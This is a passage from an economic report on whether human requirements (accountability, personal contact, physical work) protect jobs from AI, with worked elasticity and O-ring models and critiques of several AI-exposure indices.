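If its cost halved every two years, a machine that costs $1 billion would take about 40 years to become as cheap as a worker who needs $1,000 to live on. The cost has to fall by a factor of a million, so the time required depends heavily on how fast it falls. Thompson and colleagues report that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. At 8% a year, the machine's cost would take about 166 years to fall that far.

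They also report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. At that rate, it would take about 12 years. Neither figure measures the cost of replacing a worker, but the range is so wide that the long-run argument is of little use to someone choosing a career. People may also keep doing some tasks long after machines are able to do them. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision in which it remains worthwhile to pay people for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

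### What would show that the protections are temporary

Today's employment figures can't show whether these protections are temporary, because lasting and temporary protections would both keep people in work now. The useful evidence will come from jobs where machines already do the work well and cheaply.

- **Signature rules.** If software produces court transcripts as accurately as people do for many years, and most jurisdictions still require a human to certify them, the protection is lasting. Early repeal would suggest that it was temporary.
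- **Customers' choices.** A stronger test than the fall in SHRM's client-preference figure is whether customers who have a better and cheaper machine available still pay extra for a person, and whether they go on doing so as the machine becomes familiar.
- **The cost of robots in ordinary buildings.** Physical protection is temporary if a robot can fix a pipe in an unfamiliar home for less than a plumber charges. Results in simulation, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on one robotics test in Anthropic's table and its predecessor 27.6%, don't establish this.
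- **Wages after a barrier falls.** In Restrepo's model, people whose work computers can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when their last such task is automated. High pay in a protected job is therefore consistent with both views. Pay that holds up after machines become able to do the whole job would count against the temporary view, particularly if it kept rising with the economy.

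## The view that a required person does not mean a preserved job

A state could require a human to certify every court transcript for the next fifty years and still need fewer court reporters each year. The third view therefore doesn't depend on laws changing or on customers getting used to machines.

Richmond argues that if each lawyer can handle much more work and lower prices bring in few new clients, the number of lawyers can fall even though somebody still has to answer for the advice.

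### From hours per file to the number of jobs

Suppose a town has 100 lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, and each client's file takes ten hours, so together they finish 400 files a week. A lawyer must spend three of those ten hours meeting the client, deciding what to advise, and checking and signing the result. The other seven hours go to research and drafting, which software makes four times as fast.

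More generally, if a share *s* of the hours must stay human and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the hours per unit of output fall to this fraction of their old level:

h = s + (1 − s)/k

Here h = 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475. A file now takes 4.75 hours, so about 48 lawyers could handle the same 400 files.

Cheaper files may attract more clients, however. Assume that labour is the whole cost of a file, that wages stay the same, and that clients get the entire saving. The price then also falls to h times its old level. If the demand elasticity is *e* at every price, the number of files is multiplied by h^(−e). Employment is hours per file times the number of files, so it changes by the factor

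h × h^(−e) = h^(1 − e)

| Demand elasticity | Files per week | Lawyers | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 580 | 69 | −31% |
| 1 | 842 | 100 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1,222 | 145 | +45% |

The human requirement is the same in all three rows, so it can't determine whether employment rises or falls, but it does affect by how much. Suppose a stricter rule required a person to do six of the ten hours. At an elasticity of 0.5, the town would lose 16% of its lawyers instead of 31%. At 1.5, it would gain only 20% instead of 45%, because the rule would keep legal services expensive.

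The assumed fourfold speed-up is also large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces have found productivity gains of 15–30% on the tasks studied. With gains of that size and an elasticity of 0.5, the town would lose only 5–8% of its lawyers. However, those experiments predate the current models.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption that labour is the only cost matters most. Law firms also pay for offices, insurance and the software itself. If labour is only half the cost of a file, the price falls to 74% of its old level rather than to 47.5%, and fewer new clients come. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 25% instead of rising by 45%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for all 100 lawyers to keep their jobs.

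Firms might also keep the saving as profit. The price then stays the same, no new clients come, and the town needs about 48 lawyers whatever the elasticity. But a faster or better service could attract clients without a price cut.

Wages will probably change too. Lawyers competing for fewer jobs might accept lower pay, which would save some of the jobs by making files cheaper still. Pay can also rise while employment falls. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes an accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping, only exceptions, problem-solving and client work. Fewer people can do that job, so those who can may earn more. If software took over the most expert part instead, more people would qualify, and pay could fall while employment rose. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) project that moderate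 exposure to generative AI will benefit workers on average and high exposure will harm them, with large differences between people in the same occupation.

Finally, the formula applies only where every file needs some human time. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says cheaper work increases demand for an occupation if buyers respond strongly to price and technology can't easily replace the human part. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a case where the second condition fails and AI workers compete with people for whole positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where the town of lawyers would be hiring, and by less than one point at elasticities of 4 and 8. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 13 of the roughly 22 jobs lost and layoffs for the rest. A profession could therefore shrink considerably with few layoffs, mostly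 at the expense of people trying to enter it.

### One signer, many files

Three human hours per file is a large requirement. Suppose instead that a lawyer only has to read and sign the result, which takes half an hour, and software does everything else almost instantly. Then h is 0.05, and one lawyer can finish 80 files a week instead of four. At an elasticity of 0.5, the town would need 22 lawyers.

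At an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives 447 lawyers, but only if clients bring 89 times as many files as before. No town has that many legal problems, so the elasticity would have to drop long before the price had fallen by 95%. Richmond also notes that AI could make an occupation's output so cheap and abundant that demand no longer keeps up. A light requirement therefore protects few jobs unless the public has a very large unmet need for the service. This assumes the law would accept such a light check.

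Employers have a reason to move towards one check per file. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, a person has to check the draft. If AI also fetches the data and builds the analysis, the person still checks only the final draft, and in the model this takes no longer. Giving a middle step back to a person would break the chain and add another check, so the employer may give AI even a step that a person does better. However, a longer chain is more likely to go wrong somewhere.

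In the formula, a longer chain means a smaller s. If a lawyer must sign at the end of a file, the firm can still automate everything before the signature, but a rule that the lawyer must meet the client partway through the work is harder to work around.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's models. AI does consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and when similar steps are compared, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. The researchers used a language model to work out the order of tasks in the O*NET occupations, but the clustering also appears in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These findings cover who does each step and don't show that employers have cut the number of people who check the work.

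Some people may also have to keep doing work that software could do. *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For example, a lawyer who has never read the documents may give poor advice on strategy. On that assumption, automating the first few tasks in a related group changes output little, because workers still do some of those tasks themselves to learn from them. Automating the rest has a larger effect.

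### Where OpenAI's elasticities come from

Whether employment rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which Richmond calls the least directly observed part of OpenAI's framework. Richmond used a language model to estimate it for each occupation. From the occupation's O*NET description, tasks and work activities, the model identified what the occupation produces. It then estimated how much more of that output buyers would want over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10% and the quality stayed the same. An estimate of 15% more means an elasticity of 1.5.

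The model was told to give higher figures where a lower price would bring in new buyers or more frequent use. It was told to give figures closer to zero where something other than price, such as emergencies, public budgets, legal mandates or licensing, limits the quantity. This helps explain why OpenAI expects tutors to gain from lower costs but puts teachers in the reorganised group. Families may buy more tutoring if it gets cheaper, while the number of children in school stays much the same.

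The estimated elasticities are 0.8 for home health aides and for maids and housekeeping cleaners, 0.7 for childcare workers, and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. In the European version, Richmond puts the median occupation at about 0.7. At that elasticity, the town would lose 20% of its lawyers. If the estimates are roughly right, higher productivity reduces employment in most occupations, which favours the third view.

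There is little reason to trust the individual numbers, though. Richmond compares the language model's figures for teachers with one measured elasticity, 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, and describes the estimates as largely consistent with the literature. But the measured figure is 1.6 to 2.4 times the model's. It also measures the demand for teachers' labour, whereas the model estimated the demand for what teachers produce. The two elasticities would match if teachers' pay were the whole cost of schooling.

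If software could speed up teaching as much as the lawyers' work, which greatly overstates what it can do, an elasticity of 0.3 would mean 41% fewer teachers and one of 0.72 would mean 19% fewer. Both are losses, so the Wisconsin figure supports the estimate that jobs would be lost, but not the estimated size of the loss.

One comparison isn't enough, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) explain in *Large Language Models*. Researchers can't tell how large a model's errors are unless they check its output against a sample of reliable measurements, and a different model or a reworded prompt may produce very different estimates. It's also unclear which model OpenAI's US study used, since the main text names GPT-5.4 and the appendix names GPT-5.4-mini.

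The US prompt may also have biased the results for licensed occupations. It pushed their elasticities towards zero where licensing limits the quantity, which makes jobs with an accountability requirement more likely to appear to shrink. Richmond left licensing out of the European estimates. Both versions cover a price cut of only 10%, so neither is a good guide to how clients would respond if AI halved the price. Richmond presents the figures as approximations that can't replace causal evidence.

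### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the formula this means s = 0.1, and if AI does the rest almost instantly, buyers would have to want ten times as much output to keep everyone employed. Gans describes another way people could stay employed, in which the remaining tenth of the job expands to fill the day. For example, a lawyer freed from routine documents might spend the time understanding the client and testing the strategy, which would give the client a better service.

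The idea is older than generative AI. In a 2015 article quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor argued that when machines take over some steps of a process, the remaining human steps usually become more valuable. He drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which one failed step can ruin the whole product, just as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

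Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through an example in which the quality of a task is proportional to the hours spent on it. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks (research, drafting, client meetings and strategy). If ten hours produce a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over research and drafting at the same quality, which leaves the lawyer 20 hours each for meetings and strategy. The quality of those two tasks doubles, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the two automated tasks were independent of the rest, saving half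 the lawyer's time would only double output.

With n tasks, of which AI does m at quality θ (where 1 is the worker's old quality), output rises if

θ^m × (n/(n − m))^(n − m) > 1

For the lawyer this is θ² × 4 > 1, so output rises if the AI's work is more than half as good as the lawyer's was. The gain must also be worth more than the firm pays for the AI. If it is, the lawyer has become more productive and will usually earn more.

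Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Whether that holds for the number of jobs depends on how the time saved is used. If the lawyers spend it on better work for the same 400 clients, and the clients pay for the improvement, all 100 keep their jobs without handling more files. If the clients thought the old quality was good enough, firms will use the time for more files, and employment again depends on the elasticity. A fourfold increase in output is also harder to sell than a twofold one. Imas warns that productivity and wages can rise alongside mass layoffs if buyers don't want the extra output.

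In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) use job advertisements to argue that automation increases the demand for detailed skills, which have a major effect on pay. This gives some support to the prediction about the value of the remaining work, but a firm can ask for better skills while hiring fewer people.

### Where the O-ring result fails

The result holds only if spending more time on the remaining work makes it better. Imas's version assumes that doubling the hours doubles the quality, which is optimistic even for legal strategy. The mechanism applies most to interpersonal requirements, since a counsellor with less paperwork can give clients more attention. It applies least where a person is needed only to be accountable, because a lawyer's signature doesn't improve with more time spent on it. A plumber who no longer writes invoices will probably use the time to visit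 more homes rather than spend longer at each one.

It also requires that some tasks stay human. Imas expects jobs with few tasks to be most at risk, because automating the last task removes the worker's entire wage, while automating one task out of twenty still leaves a worker to pay. Long-haul trucking is the main example, since most of the job is driving. If a person always had to do some of the tasks, an employer couldn't automate the last one. But the employer could still save money by employing fewer people in the same role. If software saves each of 100 workers a twentieth of their time, 95 can do the work.

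Employers can also split a job up. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how hard it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI does one task on its own and a person does the rest, so workers lose out if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, and AI helps the worker without replacing them. A summary of a talk at Princeton cites radiologists, who read scans but also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, despite Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. According to the same summary, AI could take over more tasks and leave only "shells of jobs" if coordination gets easier.

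A requirement that a person do part of a job is weak evidence of how strongly the job's tasks are bundled together. The law may require a lawyer's signature without requiring the same lawyer to do the research, which junior staff already do in many firms. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

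The town of lawyers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose lawyers do only the three hours of work on each file that require a human, and paralegals on the same pay do the seven hours of research and drafting. At an elasticity of 0.5, total employment still falls by 31%. But the number of files rises by 45%, and lawyers still spend three hours on each, so the town employs 45% more lawyers and 64% fewer paralegals.

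## How indices score accountability, contact with people and physical work

OpenAI's labels and SHRM's barriers show that a job needs a person, but not how strong the need is. Several research teams have scored these requirements and combined the scores with exposure. In some of these indices, a requirement only lowers a job's exposure, while in others it can reduce a task's exposure to zero.

### Discounting a job's exposure

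*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) builds the IMF's index on an earlier exposure measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which rates human abilities instead of tasks. Crowd workers judged how closely each of 52 abilities relates to each of ten uses of AI. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, and an occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, with more weight on those the job uses most.

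Lawyers and telemarketers are about equally exposed on this measure. To tell such jobs apart, the IMF team added a score for *complementarity* (θ), the likelihood that AI supports workers in an occupation rather than replaces them.

The score comes mostly from O*NET's *work contexts*, which rate the social and physical conditions of each job from 0 to 100. The team chose 11 of the 57 contexts. They added the *job zone*, a five-step scale of how much education and training a job needs, and multiplied it by 20 to put it on a similar scale. These 12 ratings form six components. The table shows the components for the letting agent, using invented ratings.

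| Component | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions 90, public speaking 20 | 55 |
| Responsibility | For other workers' results 50, for others' health and safety 40 | 45 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work 50, physical closeness to others 50 | 50 |
| Criticality | Consequence of error 40, freedom to decide 80, frequency of decisions 75 | 65 |
| Routine | Lack of automation 70, lack of structure 80 | 75 |
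| Skills | Job zone 3 | 60 |

θ is the average of the six components divided by 100, which gives the letting agent 0.58. That is also the median across real occupations. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest score, 0.31, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons the highest, 0.78. The adjustment is then

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

If all three occupations started with an exposure of 1, hand cutters would stay at 1.00, letting agents would drop to 0.73 and surgeons to 0.53. No occupation can lose more than 47% of its exposure, so even a job that the law entirely barred machines from doing would keep more than half of it.

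Averaging also limits how much any single requirement can affect the score. The consequence of error is one of three ratings in one of six components, so raising it from 0 to 100 adds only about 0.06 (1/18) to θ. As a result, a job with one overwhelming reason to need a person can score lower than a job with several mild ones.

Pizzinelli and colleagues accept that the protection may fade. In a variant of the formula, they multiply (θ − 0.31) by a weight between 0 and 1, which would fall as the technology improves and people come to trust it. At a weight of 0.5 the largest possible discount is 23.5%, and at 0 there is no discount. They don't estimate how fast the weight will fall.

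### What the six components measure

The IMF team gives a reason for each component, and the reasons cover all three human requirements. The O*NET ratings fit them less well.

The communication component reflects the idea that social norms may keep people in some roles, such as trial lawyers who persuade juries or doctors who explain diagnoses. But its main rating is how often workers have face-to-face discussions, and discussions with colleagues count as much as those with clients. An office worker who has a meeting every hour therefore scores high, even if customers wouldn't notice if a machine did the job.

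Responsibility is included on the argument that accountability and ethical decisions call for human oversight, especially in health care. However, O*NET's question is about workers' responsibility for the results of *other workers*, so it measures supervision. A lawyer who is solely responsible for a contract gets little credit for it, and professionals as a group score very low on this component.

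Criticality comes closer to measuring accountability. The team expects society to want human judgement where mistakes are serious and decisions are frequent, as in air traffic control and critical care nursing. But none of the 12 ratings shows whether the law requires a licence or a signature.

The physical component reflects the cost of the machinery that AI would need to work outdoors or close to other people. The IMF index leaves out O*NET's ratings for cramped work spaces and for time spent handling objects. As a result, working under a sink doesn't raise a plumber's score, and hand cutters rank last in the index although they work with their hands.

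The other two components, routine and skills, aren't human requirements in the sense used here. Routine is included because machines have historically replaced work that follows a script. Skills is included because occupations with long training have more room to teach people to use AI. More exposed occupations tend to have slightly higher complementarity when skills is included (a correlation of 0.17), but lower complementarity when it is left out (−0.21). The higher complementarity of exposed professionals therefore comes more from their education than from requirements that a human do the work.

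Pizzinelli and colleagues say that they chose the contexts using their own judgement. They also warn that workers in high-complementarity occupations can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI.

### Negative scores and the missing zero

The discount for complementarity lowers exposure scores only if they are positive. Researchers often standardise an index so that the average occupation scores 0 and less exposed occupations have negative scores. If surgeons had a standardised exposure of −1, multiplying by 0.53 would give −0.53, which is a higher score. The discount would raise the score of every other below-average occupation in the same way.

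The IMF paper doesn't discuss this case. Its exposure formula averages positive ratings, so the raw scores should all be positive. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024), in *Follow the money*, used the same formula and got scores above 6.1 for both lawyers and database administrators.

Positive scores don't remove the problem entirely, because the exposure index has no natural zero. It shows which occupations are more exposed than others, not how exposed any of them is. For example, if job A has an exposure of 6.2 and a θ of 0.70, and job B has an exposure of 5.2 and a θ of 0.50, the discounted scores are 3.78 for A and 4.21 for B, so B looks more exposed. Subtracting 4 from both exposure scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the discounted scores become 1.34 for A and 0.97 for B, so A looks more exposed.

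One of the IMF team's main findings is that workers in the United States and Britain are much more exposed than those in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa before the adjustment, but that the gap almost disappears afterwards. How much the gap narrows may depend on where the scale starts.

The team's counts of workers avoid this difficulty because they depend only on whether an occupation's exposure and θ are above or below the median. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, of which clerical work is typical. These workers are the most at risk of displacement.

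Statistics Canada followed the same approach in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024), which combines the US job ratings with Canadian census data for May 2021:

| Group | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure, low complementarity | 4.2 million | 31% |
| High exposure, high complementarity | 3.9 million | 29% |
| Low exposure | 5.4 million | 40% |

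Education and health care professionals were more likely than others to be in the high-complementarity group. The shares were almost the same in 2016. This is expected because the index rates each occupation once, so the shares can change only when people move between occupations.

The cut-off for high exposure is the median, so about half of all occupations fall in the high-exposure group whatever AI can do. The first two rows therefore don't show that AI could do 60% of Canadian jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues also warn that the underlying index can't be used to give a headline figure for how many workers are exposed.

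### Rating each barrier separately

A single score also hides which requirement protects the work from automation. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rate the barriers separately because they expect them to fall at different speeds. Their CDR taxonomy gives each piece of work three ratings from 0 to 4.

| Level | Cognitive complexity (C) | Deployment difficulty (D) | Regulatory restrictions (R) |
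|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Purely digital | No rule or norm |
| 1 | Follows a procedure | Sensing or moving around | Customers or custom expect a professional |
| 2 | Judgement in context | Handling objects in a controlled workplace | Professional standards or liability |
| 3 | Expert synthesis | Handling objects in unpredictable surroundings | A statute reserves the act for licence holders |
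| 4 | Creating new knowledge | Sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | The act needs a person by definition, as with sworn testimony |

O*NET tasks often combine different kinds of work, so the researchers divided them into *detailed work activities*, a finer O*NET category. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" is split into diagnosis, which is digital but takes judgement (C2, D0), and repair, which follows a procedure in unpredictable surroundings (C1, D3). This produced 23,850 task-activity pairs.

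Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated every pair using a profile of the occupation. When the ratings differed, the researchers gave each model the others' reasoning, had it rate the pair again, and used the majority rating. They then weighted each pair by employment and by the time workers spend on it.

They estimate that AI can currently do work up to cognitive level 2. The following breakdown of US labour time is derived from their published shares and counts each hour under the first description that fits.

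| Kind of work | Share of labour time |
|---|---|
| Needs something physical (D1 or higher) | 51.1% |
| Digital, but beyond AI's cognitive reach | 4.1% |
| Digital and within reach, but restricted by professional standards or law | 4.5% |
| Digital, within reach and unrestricted | 40.2% |

The paper's summary describes a further 19.6% of labour time as blocked by regulation. This figure covers all restricted work: 11.5% under professional standards, 8.0% under statutes and 0.1% that needs a person by definition. Most of this work is also physical or too difficult for AI, so removing all the restrictions would raise the 40.2% only to 44.7%.

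By this count, the need for a body keeps far more work from being automated than accountability does. Better AI reasoning would make little more work automatable, since only 4.1% is digital work above level 2. The physical share includes work that involves sensing or moving around but not handling objects, which makes up 14.8% of labour time and may be easier to automate.

The small figure for accountability is partly due to how the models rated it. They first identified any rule about who may do the work, then checked whether it stops a licensed professional from *using AI to help*. A doctor who reads a scan with AI still makes the diagnosis, so the rating drops from 3 to 2. Most tasks in licensed occupations end up at 0 or 1.

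Like Eloundou and colleagues, the researchers ask whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and the approach suits that question. But the 4.5% must therefore be lower than the share of digital work in which a person has to decide or sign.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe the restricted steps in licensed work as thin chokepoints, typically a final sign-off or a physical procedure. They expect licensed professionals to remain necessary, but fewer may be needed, so requiring a person for these steps does not guarantee that existing jobs are preserved.

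The interpersonal requirement has almost no effect on the results. A customer's preference for a person rates only 1, and the headline figure treats level 1 as no barrier. The researchers expect such preferences to give way within one to three years where machines are much cheaper. Client preference, the most common barrier in SHRM's surveys, is therefore left out on the basis of a forecast rather than evidence that customers have changed. Levels 0 and 1 together make up 80.4% of labour time, and the paper doesn't separate them.

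### How well the ratings match other data

The physical ratings agree fairly well with GPT-4's 2023 ratings of which tasks were exposed. Treating every task at D1 or above as unexposed reproduces 81% of them. Adding the regulatory ratings doesn't improve the match. GPT-4 was rating what a text-only model could do, which excludes seeing or handling anything in the physical world.

The regulatory ratings are harder to confirm. The researchers compared them with a dataset of state licensing laws and found that the models gave a rating of 3 to only about half of the tasks in licensed occupations. They consider this reasonable, because a nurse needs a licence to give controlled drugs but not to note a patient's temperature. They are probably right about nurses, but it's unclear how low the match would have to be to count against the ratings.

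The comparison isn't independent either, since the models' input already included each occupation's licensing status from the same dataset. In 18 licensed occupations, the models classified 11% to 44% of tasks as restricted, depending on the model. They also did poorly on softer rules, identifying a restriction in only four of ten occupations with professional certification but no state licence.

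The researchers tried two more ratings and dropped both. One, for physical presence, scored a janitor as being as protected from automation as a priest giving communion, although a robot can clean a floor and nobody thinks it can perform a sacrament. They moved the engineering part of that rating into D and the rest into R.

They also tried rating the consequences of failure but dropped the rating, partly because serious consequences are a reason to keep AI out only if it makes more mistakes than people. If it makes fewer, they are a reason to use it. This objection applies to the IMF's criticality component, and even more to an index in which risk alone can rule AI out.

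### Letting one risk veto a task

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) introduces an index called the Tech-Risk Dual-Factor model. Four open language models rated 2,087 detailed work activities for how far AI can do them (0 to 3) and how much harm a failure would cause (1 to 5). A harm rating of 4 means legal action, a severe reputational crisis or a major safety incident, and a 5 means danger to life, the loss of a licence or bankruptcy. The two ratings determine each activity's automation score.

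| AI capability | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a language model can do it alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2: it needs tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1: it needs links to other systems | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0: it needs a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task then gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. Suppose the letting agent's lease task consists of drafting the lease, which scores 0.7, and making the final decision, which scores 0. The task scores 0 rather than the average of 0.35. Gao and Huang justify this with the O-ring model. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance.

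Only 41 of 923 occupations, or 4.4%, score 0.60 or more. Another 44.2% score between 0.30 and 0.60, and 51.4% score below 0.30. Data scientists (0.71) and editors (0.70) score highest. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons, cement masons and dishwashers score 0.

The result that risky work is safe from AI follows directly from the table of scores. Gao and Huang partly acknowledge this when they describe the vetoes as hard-coded. They chose the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 by judgement and suggest that insurance and settlement data could improve them. Stricter and looser values barely changed the ranking of occupations, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. But all three versions use the same ratings, so this doesn't show that the ratings are right.

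The ratings also mix capability with risk, which the model is supposed to separate. The instructions to the language models reserve capability level 0 for complex physical work, "highly nuanced emotional support" and critical moral or legal decisions, so all three human requirements lower the capability score before the model accounts for risk. The dishwasher's 0 presumably comes from this instruction, since a badly washed plate rarely causes a large financial loss. The model therefore can't establish that risk is what limits automation, although the paper's title suggests it is.

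Because the lowest-scoring activity in a task sets the score for the whole task, scores also depend on how O*NET happens to group activities. If O*NET listed drafting a lease and deciding on the tenant as separate tasks, drafting would still score 0.7.

Another weakness is that the language models were given each activity without the occupation it belongs to. A casino cashier carries out financial transactions by handling cash, while an online merchant does so by confirming orders by email. The Tech-Risk model gives both the same score, but the CDR taxonomy can rate them differently.

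To check the language models' ratings, 31 experts from technology, law, ethics and management scored 100 of the activities. Their rankings for capability closely matched the models' (a correlation of 0.88), but their rankings for risk matched less closely (0.53 for the legal and management experts, 0.57 for the technologists). On the activities where the models disagreed most with each other, the legal and management experts gave an average risk score of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51.

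Gao and Huang think the difference reflects caution among people who would have to answer for a failure. They didn't raise the models' ratings to match, because the table already penalises risk heavily. But the panel was small, and disagreement about risk matters a great deal because raising a risk rating from 3 to 4 can cut a score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Inferring the requirements from what companies build

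All of these methods depend on someone's opinion of which work needs a person. Fenoaltea and colleagues looked instead at where entrepreneurs and investors put their effort. If AI could do much of a job but hardly anyone is trying to automate it, the obstacle may be something other than technical difficulty.

The AI Startup Exposure index is based on 958 AI companies that Y Combinator, a US investor in new technology firms, funded between 2005 and March 2024. For each pairing of a company with one of 1,016 occupations, the language model Llama 3 used descriptions of both to assess whether the company's product could directly replace people in some of the job's tasks. An occupation's score is the share of companies for which the answer was yes.

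General office clerks score highest on this index, while magistrate judges, paediatric surgeons and professional athletes are near the bottom. Lawyers and database administrators use similar abilities and have nearly the same exposure on the older measure by Felten and colleagues, but on this index database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05. Among occupations with high exposure on the Felten measure, those that need the most education and experience tend to attract the fewest startups.

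Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the low scores of judges and doctors largely to ethics and the harm mistakes can cause. This can't be confirmed from the index, which has no data on why companies chose their products. The scores could also be low because surgery is physically difficult and courts may be a small market.

Counting companies also gives more weight to general products. A firm that sells software for organising documents may count towards hundreds of office occupations, while one that sells legal research tools counts towards very few. If a single startup automated nearly all of a lawyer's work, the lawyers' score would rise by only 1/958, or about 0.001. A company counts towards an occupation if its product can replace even one task, so the index doesn't show how much of a job could be automated. According to the paper that introduced it, the index isn't a measure of how replaceable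 workers are. Its data also end in March 2024, so it misses products since built on much more capable models.

### How the indices treat the same signature

Suppose a new law said that only a licensed agent may sign a lease. The letting agent's IMF score wouldn't change, because none of the ratings behind it covers legal requirements. The CDR taxonomy would probably mark the signing as restricted but still classify the drafting as something AI can do. In the Tech-Risk model, the score for the whole lease task, including the drafting, could drop to 0. The startup index would change only if the law affected which companies got funding.

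| Index | What it rates | Source of the requirement score | Effect on exposure | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF complementarity index | Occupations | O*NET ratings of working conditions and training | Discounts it by up to 47% | About 30% of US workers have high exposure and low complementarity |
| CDR taxonomy | Activities within tasks | Three language models | Blocks it for physical work and for work under professional or legal restrictions | 40.2% of US labour time is within AI's reach and unrestricted |
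| Tech-Risk model | Activities | Four language models | Blocks it at risk 5, caps it at 0.3 at risk 4 | 4.4% of occupations are highly exposed |
| AI Startup Exposure index | Occupations | None; inferred from startups' products | Neither blocks nor discounts it | Lawyers score about 0.05, database administrators about 0.8 |

The 40.2% and the 4.4% are compatible because the CDR figure counts hours of work, in any occupation, that AI could help people finish in half the time, while the Tech-Risk figure counts occupations in which AI could do most of the important tasks without a person.

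## How much the count depends on the index's design

These indices differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters most, so Mouchel and colleagues build a single index several ways and recount the workers each time. They count between 30 and 69 million US workers in highly exposed occupations, depending on two design choices.

### One index, four versions

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. As in 2023, they rated whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but the instructions now specified an AI agent of 2026.

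In one run, the models saw little more than the occupation and the task. In the other, they also received a *context* with three parts:

- Up to five passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts.
- Six O*NET ratings of the occupation, including how often workers have face-to-face discussions and how responsible they are for other people's health and safety.
- An instruction to split the task into two to five subtasks and to label the whole task by the subtasks that take most of the time.

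The second choice was how to combine the seven ratings. Mouchel and colleagues either averaged them with equal weights or *calibrated* them, weighting each model so that the scores matched records of Claude use as closely as possible.

| Version | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores (GPT-4) | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| No context, not calibrated | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
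| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| Context, not calibrated | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

Without calibration, adding the context moves about 30 million workers out of the highly exposed group. Some of that change may reflect human requirements, since the context mentions personal contact and responsibility. But the researchers added all three parts of the context together, so the news passages or the rule about time could account for most of the change. The context didn't make the models better at ranking tasks by whether people use Claude for them, but it did raise the correlation between the scores of whole occupations and Claude use from 0.60 to 0.66.

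The advantage of calibration is that it ties the models' opinions to behaviour. But so few tasks show any Claude use that the model with the lowest scores fits best. That was Alibaba's Qwen3, which got 51% of the weight, while two other models got none. Even Qwen3's average of 0.205 was three times the average in the usage data, so calibration mostly gave more weight to the lowest-scoring model. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

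### Why court reporters and paediatricians fell

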